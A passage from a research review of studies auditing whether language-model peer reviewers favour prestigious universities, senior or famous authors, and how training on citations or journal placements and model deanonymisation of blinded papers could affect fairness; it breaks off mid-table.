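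The change in the rejection rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and Howell and colleagues ran many other tests. If a researcher runs 65 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{65}$, or about 96%. In the August 2026 revision of their study, Howell and colleagues therefore applied Holm's correction to their comparisons within fields and groups of authors. This method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 65 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/65, the next below 0.05/64, and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that result and all later ones count as not significant.

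The penalty in the editor's score remained significant after the correction in all three fields, at 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. The penalty in the reviewer's score remained significant only in the physical sciences. Prestige had no significant effect on rejection within any field, even before correction, although the estimate for biology was a sizeable 1.6 percentage points. The gap in rejection between women and men was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at the elite ones, and this difference remained significant after correction.

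The first version, from September 2025, made stronger claims. It described a "clear rejection penalty" for low-prestige affiliations and reported a 1.6% loss in the editor's score. The revision describes the effects on rejection as smaller and mostly fragile, and treats the lower quality scores as the main finding.

Even the corrected results come from only ten papers. The more than 400,000 responses give a very precise estimate of how GPT-4o mini treated those ten, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would treat others. All ten had already appeared in a selective journal, so the experiment did not test whether prestige matters more for weaker submissions. Howell and colleagues expect that it does, which seems plausible, because a small change in score is more likely to change the decision on those submissions.

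*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used many more papers, 330 in all, with three from each of 110 economics journals. The study asked four models to act as reviewers for one of the field's top five journals. The models scored each paper on a six-point scale from "definite reject" to "accept as is". Each paper appeared once without an author, once under each of six universities and once under each of twenty names. The table shows how many points each university added to the anonymous version's score.

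| University | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | LLaMA 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| London School of Economics | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| University of Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

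All four models scored papers significantly higher when they were attributed to MIT than when they were anonymous. The gap between MIT and Chulalongkorn ranged from 0.12 points for LLaMA to 0.26 for Claude. After adjusting for length and field, GPT-4o mini rated papers from the second quarter of the ranked journals about 0.3 points below those from the top quarter. The effect of MIT's name was about three-quarters as large.

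GPT-4o mini raised the scores of MIT and Harvard and left those of the three less famous universities about where they would have been without a name. Gemma also raised the scores of the famous universities, but it slightly lowered those of the rest.

### Famous authors and strong publication records

An author's reputation can affect a model's score more than a university's. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested the same papers with the names of ten leading economists and with ten randomly generated names. The leading men's names raised GPT-4o mini's score by 0.39 points over the anonymous version, Gemma's by 0.40 and LLaMA's by 0.23. The leading women's names raised these scores slightly less. Claude did not significantly favour either group, even though it had the largest score gap between MIT and Chulalongkorn. A model that doesn't favour famous authors can therefore still be influenced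 by their universities.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found something similar when they kept the author's name and university fixed and changed the author's seniority or publication record. Nearly all of the nine models favored a senior principal investigator over an undergraduate more often than the reverse. In four of the models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the senior researcher got the higher score in more than a quarter of comparisons on accepted papers. An author with 100 publications at top venues also did better than one with none. For several models, this gap was wider than the one between strong and weak institutions.

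These preferences could harm little-known institutions even if a model ignored affiliations. Researchers with a hundred papers at top venues work disproportionately at famous universities and company labs, so a model that favors their records also favors those institutions.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, tested the effect of an author's reputation on much newer models: three of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They chose 600 submissions to ICLR 2026, covering the whole range of human ratings, and usually showed the models only the abstract and introduction. Some copies had no author line. The others described the author as a less established researcher with few publications, a mid-career researcher, or a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. None of the descriptions mentioned a university.

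In four of the five models, ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on the 0-to-10 scale as the author went from the least to the most established. Claude Opus 5's ratings rose by 0.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings did not show this rise. GPT-5.5, also made by OpenAI, did respond to reputation, so the developer alone does not account for the difference. Zhao and colleagues do not explain it.

The half-point effect of an author's reputation is a noticeable share of the gap between the models' ratings of weak and strong papers, because the models used only the middle of the scale. Papers that human reviewers had rated 2.7 on average received between 4.3 and 5.6 from the models, and papers that the reviewers had rated 6.4 received between 5.7 and 6.5. The gap was 3.7 points for the human reviewers and at most 2.2 points for any model.

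Giving the models more to read did not remove the effect. Averaged over all five models, the gap between the most and least established authors was 0.39 points with the abstract alone, 0.32 with the introduction added and 0.32 with the full main text. Under three different sets of instructions, Zhao and colleagues found gaps of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.18, all in the same direction as before. The run that gave 0.18 appears to use the same instructions and text as one of the earlier runs, which gave 0.32. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the average could plausibly be either figure.

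### A transfer from one author to another

Zhao and colleagues also offer a simple formula for what happens when reviewers can see who wrote a paper. They measure an author's reputation $\pi$ from 0 to 1 and write the expected rating as

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \pi] = \bar{q}(\pi) + \gamma \times \begin{cases} \bar{\pi} & \text{if the name is hidden} \\ \pi & \text{if the name is visible} \end{cases}$$

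The term $\bar{q}(\pi)$ is the average quality of papers by authors with that reputation. It can rise with reputation, since established researchers may simply write better papers. The number $\gamma$ is how much reviewers reward reputation itself. When the name is hidden, they treat everyone as an author of average reputation, $\bar{\pi}$. Subtracting one case from the other removes the quality term and leaves the effect of showing the name:

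$$\text{premium} = \gamma \times (\pi - \bar{\pi})$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and five authors have reputations of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.4. When their names are visible, the most established author gains 0.25 points and the next gains 0.05, while the other three lose 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The gains and losses cancel, which is why Zhao and colleagues describe the effect as a transfer from less to more established authors.

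They cancel because the formula assumes that reviewers treat an anonymous author as average. Real models may not. GPT-4o mini rejected fewer papers when almost any name was attached, and in the economics experiment it scored papers with even random names about 0.1 points higher than papers with no name. But a conference with limited space accepts papers by comparing them with one another. If every named author gains and famous ones gain most, the others can still lose places to them. The formula therefore describes acceptances better than it describes scores.

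To estimate $\gamma$ for human reviewers, Zhao and colleagues used the public record of ICLR 2026, with ratings for more than 18,000 submissions. They treated a paper as open if a preprint had appeared before review began and as blind if none appeared before the decision. They excluded papers whose preprints appeared in between. Among papers with a final decision, 5,189 counted as open and 6,700 as blind.

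They sorted institutions into ten tiers, using the QS ranking for universities and a language model's judgement for companies. When they used the average tier of a paper's authors, ratings rose by 0.071 points for each step up in tier among open papers and by 0.050 among blind ones. The difference, 0.021 (p = 0.008), is their estimate of $\gamma$ per tier. Using only the highest-placed author gave a difference of 0.015 (p = 0.041). Using only the first author gave 0.007, which could easily be due to chance.

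From the bottom tier to the top, these differences add up to between 0.06 and 0.19 points. At least 70% of the slope between reputation and ratings for open papers also appeared among blind papers, which had no preprint. There it presumably reflects better work, more resources or whatever else reviewers could see in the text. After Holm's correction for the three tests, only the result for average tier would remain significant.

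The estimate has the same weakness as Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of preprinted papers, since authors choose whether to post a preprint. The open papers came from better-ranked universities, with an average QS rank of 343 against 427 for the blind papers. Zhao and colleagues regard the estimate as an upper limit on the effect of reputation. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no reliable gap in reviewers' scores, but that finding covers only borderline papers, whose scores were similar to begin with.

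Reputation had its largest effect near the borderline. Among open papers, one step up by the highest-placed author raised the chance of an average rating of at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points. For ratings of at least 2 or at least 7, the increase was 0.3 points or less. Many papers have ratings near the middle, so even a small, uniform shift would carry more of them past a threshold there than past one at either end. The larger effect near the borderline therefore does not necessarily mean that reviewers pay more attention to names when they are undecided.

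Zhao and colleagues say their simulation supports a causal reading of the ICLR record. The support is limited because the simulation tests how Claude and GPT respond to a described reputation, which cannot show why human reviewers gave their ratings.

### Two models that hardly responded

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that author identity had almost no effect on review scores. He tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, on 165 papers from ICLR 2026. Each paper appeared without an author, with authors at highly ranked universities, and with authors at invented institutions that sounded small. The models reviewed every version three times, and he averaged the scores.

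| Model | Anonymous | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

The gaps between high and low prestige are 0.06 and 0.05 points on a ten-point scale. They are in the same direction as the gaps in the other audits, but so small that they would affect almost no decisions.

Alharbi also tested whether the models checked famous authors' work less carefully, a kind of favouritism that audits recording only scores would miss. He inserted 145 errors into 55 papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. Compared with the anonymous version, the odds of finding an error were 1.09 times as high with a prestigious affiliation and 1.04 times as high with an unknown one. Both differences could be due to chance. But the models found only 12% of the errors with ordinary instructions and 22%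 when told to check for inconsistencies, so an author's identity could have made little difference.

The models' scores also barely separate bad papers from good ones. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the two models' averages for every group fell between 7.0 and 8.1. A model that gives bad and good papers nearly the same score is of little use as a reviewer, even though it will probably also give nearly the same score to MIT and an unknown college.

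Some other findings are similar to Alharbi's. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite Selena Shen and colleagues' study of transplantation research as evidence that affiliation bias can be weak or insignificant, especially in openly available models. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' own audit, both Llama models produced ties in more than nine out of ten comparisons.

### Why the results differ

The audits changed different things about the author and measured the results on different scales.

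| Audit | What the author line changed | Papers | Gap between high and low status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | University, country and name together | 252 from ICLR 2025 | High status won 2–27% of comparisons, low status 1–11% |
| Howell and colleagues | University within an American state | 10 published in *PNAS* | Scores 1.0% and 0.6% apart |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | University alone, or name alone | 330 in economics | MIT 0.12–0.26 points above Chulalongkorn, out of 6 |
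| Zhao and colleagues | Seniority and citations | 600 from ICLR 2026 | 0.2–0.6 points out of 10 in four of five models |
| Alharbi | Highly ranked or invented institution | 165 from ICLR 2026 | 0.05–0.06 points out of 10 |

Three of these audits tested GPT-4o mini, and it favoured the more prestigious university in all of them. The gap was about 1% when both universities were in the same American state. In economics, where the comparison was between MIT and a university in Thailand, the gap was about 0.2 points on a six-point scale. The papers and instructions also differed, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but a wider contrast between institutions should produce a larger effect.

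When Macharla Vasu and colleagues replaced MIT with Midlands State, they changed the university's rank, its country and the author's likely ethnicity, so it is hard to say which of these the models responded to. Four of their eight weaker institutions were in countries with no stronger institution in the sample. The others allow comparisons within a country, such as TU Munich with Rostock, but the published win rates combine all the comparisons. Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by staying within one state, so their result cannot show how GPT-4o mini treats universities in under-resourced regions. Measuring the effect of country alone would require comparing equally ranked universities in rich and poor countries, which none of the audits does.

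Zhao and colleagues tested a much blunter signal, a line saying that the author is well known. A real title page gives a name and an address but almost never includes such a line, and a model might treat it as an instruction about how good the paper ought to be. Their result shows that recent models can respond to reputation when it is stated outright, but not how the same models would react to an unfamiliar university.

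The bunching of scores between 7 and 8 is a more likely reason for the lack of an effect in Alharbi's experiment than the use of invented colleges. Those colleges may have been too weak a signal. A model's training data presumably includes a good deal about the University of Lagos and nothing about a place that does not exist, so a made-up name tests unfamiliarity more than low standing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Alharbi's highly ranked universities did not raise the scores either.

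Coarse scores can hide an effect in other audits too. If a model would give one version of a paper 6.8 and the other 7.2 but can answer only in whole numbers, both get a 7. This helps explain the many ties that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found. They found larger gaps when they examined the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible score. In the economics experiment, LLaMA 3.3 gave papers an average of 5.72 out of 6, which left little room for higher scores. Howell and colleagues used a 100-point scale and tens of thousands of responses for each task, so they could detect differences that a smaller audit would have missed.

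The choice of model affects the results. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed on the same 600 papers with the same author lines, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not favour papers attributed to famous economists, although three other models did. Most of the evidence about named universities comes from models released in 2024 or early 2025, while the evidence from recent models concerns seniority and citations. A journal therefore cannot safely infer from either whether its own system favours famous universities.

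None of these experiments gave the same altered papers to human reviewers, so they cannot show whether AI is more biased than people. Affiliation allows a rough comparison. In Howell and colleagues' audit, a less prestigious university raised the odds of a rejection recommendation by about 8%. At WSDM, a top-50 university raised human reviewers' odds of recommending acceptance by 58%. The WSDM figure may be too high, and the AI figure is probably too low because the *PNAS* papers had already passed peer review.

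## What AI reviewers learn from past publications and decisions

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, where Harvard presumably appears alongside prizes and discoveries far more often than a small teaching college does. A model can therefore associate Harvard with prizes and discoveries without anyone telling it that papers from Harvard deserve higher scores. Developers then train the model further on example answers and people's ratings of its output, which can weaken some of these associations. A few research groups also train a model on past reviews, journal placements or citation counts after that.

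Any of these stages could lead a model to treat an author's standing as a sign of quality. Researchers have found clear evidence of these links but know less about how they change a paper's score.

### Invented careers

Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, invent CVs to see what it associates with different universities. They gave it the forty names, ten fields and four universities from their audit, and it wrote five CVs for each combination, 8,000 in all. The elite universities were Harvard and Stanford. The other two were Bridgewater State University in Massachusetts and California State University, Stanislaus, neither of which is among the nationally ranked research universities.

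After adjustment for field, gender and ethnicity, the invented researchers at the less prestigious universities had about 63% fewer publications and 74% fewer citations. Their odds of having tenure, a permanent academic post, were about 26 times lower. This reverses the real pattern, since tenure is more common at American institutions that do less research. The model was right that tenure is more common among men than women, but it exaggerated the gap. In the CVs, 54.6% of men and 31.1% of women had tenure, compared with 53.7% and 40.8% of full-time teaching staff in the United States.

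Howell and colleagues call the lower scores in their audit bias because the papers were identical under every name, so the affiliation added no information about them. One can still reasonably guess that someone at a teaching-focused university has published less, but the audit cannot show whether using an author's background as a clue would improve or worsen scores across papers of varying quality.

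The CVs are also incomplete evidence about what caused the lower scores. A different model, GPT-4o mini, scored the papers. The CVs also showed a large gap between men and women, but in the audit a woman's name lowered the editor's score by only 0.2% and had no clear effect on the reviewer's. If the two models share these associations, a model can strongly associate a group with weaker careers without giving that group's papers much lower scores.

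### University names in AI reviews

Some AI reviews mention the author's university outright. In the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite listed an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a minor concern that "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". Another review read, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign" (CMU is Carnegie Mellon University). A few reviews favored little-known institutions instead. In some of these, the model guessed that the paper might be the author's first and rated it slightly higher.

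The reviewing instructions put strengths and weaknesses before the rating, so a remark about a university could have influenced the rating. But such remarks were occasional and didn't reliably show which models respond to prestige. Gemini's reviews included comments on weaker universities but never on stronger ones. DeepSeek R1 usually mentioned affiliations neutrally, yet both DeepSeek models in the audit gave the higher score to the stronger institution more often than to the weaker one. An editor who searched AI reviews for comments about universities would miss this kind of preference.

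### Differences hidden by whole-number scores

The many ties in the audit came partly from whole-number scores. Before a model prints a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number. In the audit, it always printed the most likely one, but Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated the average rating that the probabilities imply. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{10} r \times P(r \mid \hat{c}, p, m)$$

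Here $p$ is the paper, $m$ is the author's details and $\hat{c}$ is the set of comments that the model has already written. Suppose that under one author's name, a model assigns probabilities of 15%, 55% and 30% to scores of 5, 6 and 7, for an average of 6.15. Under another name, the probabilities are 25%, 55% and 20%, and the average is 5.95. The model prints a 6 both times, so the stated scores are the same.

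With Ministral 8B, a small open-weight model, the stronger institution won 4.3% of comparisons between accepted papers on stated scores and 68.6% on average ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret this as a hidden bias that later training may have masked. However, the weaker institution's wins also rose, from 1.5% to 26.6%, because ties almost disappeared. The table leaves out ties and shows how often the stronger institution won among accepted papers, for the seven models with published averages.

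| Model | Ties: stated score / average rating | Stronger institution's share of non-ties: stated score / average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 94.2% / 4.8% | 74% / 72% |
| Mistral Small | 80.5% / 4.9% | 72% / 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 67.5% / 20.5% | 70% / 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% / 15.5% | 61% / 67% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 76.9% / 2.7% | 59% / 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 77.8% / 2.9% | 58% / 55% |
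| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.5% / 12.5% | 56% / 60% |

The share fell in five models and rose in two. Average ratings therefore show many small differences that rounding had hidden, but they don't show a consistently stronger preference for famous institutions. A lead of just 0.01 points also counts as a win, so a win rate of 68.6% could come from tiny gaps.

Small gaps in probability can still affect reviews, because chatbots often pick each word at random in proportion to its probability instead of always picking the most likely one. In the example above, the paper would then get a 7 in 30% of reviews under one name and in 20% under the other.

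### Gender, nationality and prestige

Howell and colleagues suggest that developers' later training has reduced the effects of gender and race on AI reviews but not the effect of prestige, which developers have not targeted. The audits are consistent with this. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on accepted papers, the stronger institution won 15.3% of comparisons and the weaker one 6.2%. When every author was at MIT, men's names won 7.8% and women's 10.0%. Across the nine models, gender effects were small and ran in both directions, unlike the effect of prestige. Howell and colleagues also cite a hiring audit in which AI models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, which could be a result of overcorrection.

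But neither audit compared a model before and after this training, so the cause remains a guess. Gender effects may have been small from the start. GPT-4.1 nano is a finished commercial model, yet the CVs it invented gave women far fewer permanent posts than men, which also counts against the theory. If later training did reduce gender bias, the reduction appeared when models scored papers but not when they wrote CVs.

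Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models rate short texts on controversial topics, sometimes with an invented source. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* reports that the models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time when no source was given. All four, including China's DeepSeek, agreed much less with the same text when it was attributed to "a person from China". The texts expressed opinions, and a model may have reacted to a mismatch between those opinions and the ones it associates with Chinese people. A methods section would probably not trigger that reaction. Still, the result shows that later training does not remove every effect of an author's identity, even for nationality, which developers might be expected to have dealt with.

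Not all models respond clearly to prestige, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026), Selena Shen and colleagues asked five open-weight models to predict which quarter of the journal rankings each of 200 papers came from, with a prestigious affiliation, a less prestigious one or none. Affiliation had no statistically significant effect on any model, although the result for Qwen 2.5 came close (p = 0.054). The test was weak because the less prestigious affiliation was the Walter Reed Army Institute, a well-known medical research centre, and because the models mostly chose the two middle quarters whatever they read. Even the most accurate model placed only 35% of papers correctly, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

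### Poverty as need and as risk

A model's associations with poor countries can also favour researchers from those countries. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) told five models to act as a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from the Global North and one from the Global South. Their classification places rich countries such as Qatar and Singapore in the South. Over more than 300,000 prompts, the large and small models made opposite choices.

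| Model | Chose the person from the Global South |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% |

These figures average over both orders of the two names, which matters because Llama chose whoever came first about three-quarters of the time. Both small models still favoured the North after adjustment for order.

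The three large models responded mainly to national income. The odds that a large model chose a researcher from the Global South were nine to ten times lower if that researcher's country was ten times richer. When both researchers came from equally rich countries, the estimated chance of choosing the one from the South was 48% for Claude, 60% for Gemini and 35% for GPT-4o. For the two small models it was 11–13%, and income had little effect on their choices. AlDahoul and colleagues suspect that safety training explains why the large models chose researchers from the South more often than the small models did, but the two groups also differed in size and training data, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

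A model that associates Nigeria with scarce resources has a reason to send a Nigerian researcher an article, but in the Gemini review the same scarcity counted as a concern about the paper. A preference for sending articles to researchers in poor countries therefore does not imply that large models favour papers from those countries. Preferences about seniority also depended on the task. Choosing among people at different career stages, GPT-4o picked the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions. When the smaller GPT-4o mini reviewed papers, it scored the senior researcher above the undergraduate more often than the reverse.

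The large models' preference also depended on having to choose between requests. In a pilot, each model received one request at a time and approved them all, regardless of country. An AI reviewer that scores each paper separately is more like the pilot, while one that ranks submissions against each other is more like the main experiment.

### Training on past reviews and journal placements

Some systems learn directly from earlier decisions. In *AI-assisted peer review* (2021), Alessandro Checco and colleagues trained a model on conference papers and their review scores, then tested whether it could predict the scores of new manuscripts from their text. Howell and colleagues cite the paper for the concern that AI could carry existing status differences into editorial decisions.

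A model can copy a preference for famous institutions even if it never sees a name. Suppose past reviewers gave each paper a score equal to its quality $q$, plus a bonus $b$ if it came from a famous laboratory. A model that learns to predict those scores from the text $x$ will, at best, give

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid x] + b \times P(\text{famous} \mid x)$$

The second term is the probability that such a text comes from a famous laboratory, multiplied by the old bonus $b$. If $b$ is half a point and using an expensive machine raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the predicted score rises by 0.3 points, on top of any increase due to the machine improving the work. The model gives higher scores to papers that show this sign of wealth because past reviewers favored famous laboratories.

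How much of the prestige bonus a model learns therefore depends on who made the original judgements and what they could see. At ICLR, area chairs' decisions on borderline papers hardly varied with prestige when there was no preprint, so a model trained on those decisions would have little of this bonus to learn. Journal placements are riskier to train on because editors usually see the authors' names.

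In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models in eight fields to predict which of four prestige tiers a published article's journal belonged to. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, and removed the authors' names, journal, methods and results. Each field had between about 2,100 and 5,600 training examples.

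The best trained model in each field was right between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology) of the time. Leading general models were right about 30% of the time, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gong and colleagues also tested people in management, where a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the best model.

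These results show that a field's top journals publish recognizable kinds of questions. This pattern could reflect good judgement about which questions matter, or a taste for familiar topics. Gong and colleagues argue that the models did more than pick up surface cues, since untrained models would otherwise have used those cues too. But an untrained model has no examples of which topics appear in which tier, so its failure does not rule out that the trained models learned a simple rule based on topic.

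Gong and colleagues suggest that journals could fast-track or quickly reject the papers a model is most confident about, and leave the uncertain ones to people. Accuracy averaged 94.6% on the most confident tenth of predictions, but this measures agreement with past journal placement. A model could confidently place a careful study of an unfashionable question in the lowest tier without being given the methods or results that might change an editor's mind.

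Old preferences can also persist for years. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 placed 46.7% of articles published after June 2025 correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. Gong and colleagues warn that such models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. They do not compare institutions or countries in their main results, so the effect on little-known universities is conjecture.

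### Training on citations

Other researchers replace reviewers' opinions with citations, in the hope of correcting reviewers' mistakes. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, first trained a small model on reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and similar venues. They then had it write four reviews of each accepted paper and used reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, to bring its ratings closer to the paper's later citations. For a paper with $c$ citations and a predicted rating $r$ from 1 to 10, the reward was

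$$10 - 1.8 \times \left| r - \min\left(10, \frac{c}{5}\right) \right|$$

Rasool and colleagues gave the model 4 extra points if it gave a rating of at least 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations, and they kept the total between 1 and 14.

A sound paper on a topic that few people study might collect 15 citations. Its target rating would then be 3, so the model would earn 10 points for rating it 3 and only 1 point for rating it 8. If a paper in a crowded field collects 200 citations, a rating of 8 earns 10.4 points. Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not adjust for the size of the field. Training with this formula therefore leads the model to give lower ratings to work with a small audience.

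It also counts any extra citations that a famous name attracts as merit, which is the same problem that weakened the outcome tests at ICLR.

The argument for such training is that it may help AI reviewers find good papers that human reviewers missed. Rasool and colleagues tested this on papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Of those that received at least 120 citations, ReviewGuard rated 10.2% at 7 or higher, while human reviewers had rated 1.8% that high. For example, the original reviewers gave MMBench, a test for models that process images and text, a rating of 5.25, and ReviewGuard gave it 7.70. The paper now has more than 1,600 citations.

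Part of this advantage may come from lenient scoring. ReviewGuard rated the 1,000 most-cited papers in the group almost a full point higher than the reviewers had, so more of them would pass a fixed mark of 7 even if its judgement were no better. Its ratings also had a higher rank correlation with later citations than human reviewers' ratings did (0.78 against 0.49), although the correlation was only 0.46 on the separate data used to tune the system. Because the main results group papers by citations and not by institution, they cannot show whether the rescued papers came from little-known places or from famous laboratories that had been unlucky with their reviewers.

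In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of field size by comparing 720,341 pairs of papers, with both papers in each pair from the same field and period. They trained two Qwen3 models to identify which paper had received clearly more citations, using only titles, abstracts and dates. The larger model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. It did about as well on papers from 2025, after the training period.

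GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% on the same test without this training. General models can therefore predict a good deal about which papers become popular, and a user who asks one to judge a paper's likely importance may get a forecast of its popularity instead. Gong and colleagues object to training on citations because citations also reflect the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. Their journal tiers partly share this weakness, since status can influence which journal accepts a paper.

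### References, costly experiments and regional topics

An AI review can also favour established institutions through its advice, such as the references it suggests. The measurements here come from models that write or recommend reference lists, not from AI reviews. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that Andres Algaba and colleagues found such models strongly favour highly cited papers, recent work, short titles and prestigious journals. It adds that biases linked to country, gender and ethnicity are weaker than in researchers' own citations, or even slightly corrected. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT also favoured highly cited papers from renowned journals, but preferred older ones.

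Models might suggest famous papers because they encountered them more often in training or because a search tool returned them first. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) removed the search tool and gave the models 30 papers for each task, drawn at random from a fixed set of 120. Every model concentrated its citations on a few papers far more than chance would predict, and persistently left out others that it had been given dozens of times. Experts who worked from the same selections showed no comparable effect. This concentration would help famous institutions only if the papers the models favoured came from them more often.

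If AI reviewers have the same tendencies, their lists of missing references would add citations to work that already has many. Authors who build on work from local journals would also get more requests to cite something else. Both effects are plausible, but experiments on reference lists cannot show how often they occur in reviews.

AI reviewers could disadvantage poorer laboratories by asking for more experiments. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite Hyungyu Shin and colleagues' finding that AI reviews give technical soundness more weight than novelty. If a model judges soundness partly by the number of datasets, control experiments or large models in a paper, it will favour teams that can afford them. Reviewers at leading conferences often ask for such additions, and a model trained on their reviews could learn to do the same. The preference for soundness has been measured, but the effect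 on poorer laboratories is conjecture, and some requests for more experiments are scientifically justified.

Audits that change only a paper's author would not detect this problem. A model could give a Stanford team and a team in Malawi the same score and the same request for an extra experiment. The request would still affect them unequally if only one team could run the experiment.

Howell and colleagues offer a related explanation for the sizeable but uncertain effect of prestige on rejections in biology. They suggest that a university's name is a better indicator of an author's capacity in fields that need expensive laboratories. But this does not fit all of their data, because the largest loss in the editor's score was in the social sciences, where laboratories matter least.

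Papers on regional topics could be at a disadvantage for a different reason. If a field's leading journals have published few studies of local government in Kenya, a model trained on journal tiers may learn to predict a low tier for such studies. Gong and colleagues' system uses a pitch that leaves out the data and methods, so their quality could not raise the prediction. Training on citations could have a similar effect on any topic with a small audience.

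General models might also learn the view, which Harris found among human readers, that research from poor countries is less relevant. An experiment on AI reviewers would have to change the place a paper studies while keeping its methods, results and authors the same. Even then, a lower score would not always be unfair, since a finding about one country's tax law may be less useful elsewhere. Bias would be clearer if a model judged that a study's findings apply widely when it is set in Ohio but only locally when it is set in Kenya.

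## Removing author names from what the AI reads

Leaving out author names is the obvious remedy for a model that responds to them, and Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding. In principle, this should work better for software than for people. A human reviewer may have heard the paper as a talk or can look up its title, and more than half of the double-blind reviewers at *Functional Ecology* knew or suspected who the authors were. A model in a closed system receives only the file that the journal sends. The journal can prepare every file the same way and keep a copy of what the model read.

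Removing names may not hide an author's identity from a model trained on millions of papers with the names attached. The model may recognize the author from the work itself, as an experienced researcher sometimes does. Recent models can do this surprisingly often, especially for authors who are well represented in their training data.

### What gives an author away

Deleting the names under the title leaves many other clues.

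| Clue | How it can identify the author |
|---|---|
| File metadata | A PDF's hidden author field may hold the name of whoever made the file |
| Acknowledgements and grant numbers | Funders often publish who holds each grant |
| Self-citations | "As we showed in [12]" points to a named paper |
| Links to code and data | The address may contain a person's or laboratory's name |
| Ethics approval | The approving board usually belongs to a named hospital or university |
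| Preprint in the training data | The model may have read the same paper with the names on it |
| Live web search | A search for the title can bring up the preprint |

Double-blind conferences ask authors to remove most of these clues themselves, but some authors fail to. At AAAI-26, according to Biswas, several papers revealed their authors through acknowledgements or links to public websites. The organizers found these papers by having a second model check the finished AI reviews and then inspecting the flagged cases by hand. The second model did not see the papers, so it could catch a clue only if there was a hint of it in the review, and it probably missed others. By the time of this check, the reviewing model had already read the clues.

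A model can still recognize a paper that has no such clues. Howell and colleagues found this while preparing ten *PNAS* papers for their audit. After they removed the authors' names, GPT-4o mini still correctly named the authors for six papers. It had no internet access, and the journal had published the papers after the model's training data ended, but preprints, working papers and press coverage had already put the titles and names into that data. The researchers altered the titles and abstracts, repeated the test and confirmed that the model could no longer name the authors. Papers in a leading journal attract more press coverage than most, so the rate for ordinary manuscripts is probably lower than six in ten.

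### Naming authors from the text alone

It is harder for a model to identify the author of a paper it has never seen. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) did this with a specialized neural network, which they trained on papers from the preprint server arXiv to choose among 2,070 authors with about 100 papers each.

General models don't need such training. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave two open-weight models only a paper's title and abstract and asked them to rank five possible authors. The papers were newer than the models' training data. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models the text of 120 new papers on language processing and asked who wrote each one, with no list of candidates and no web access.

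| Study | What the software read | Possible authors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauersfeld and colleagues | Whole paper | 2,070 | 73% |
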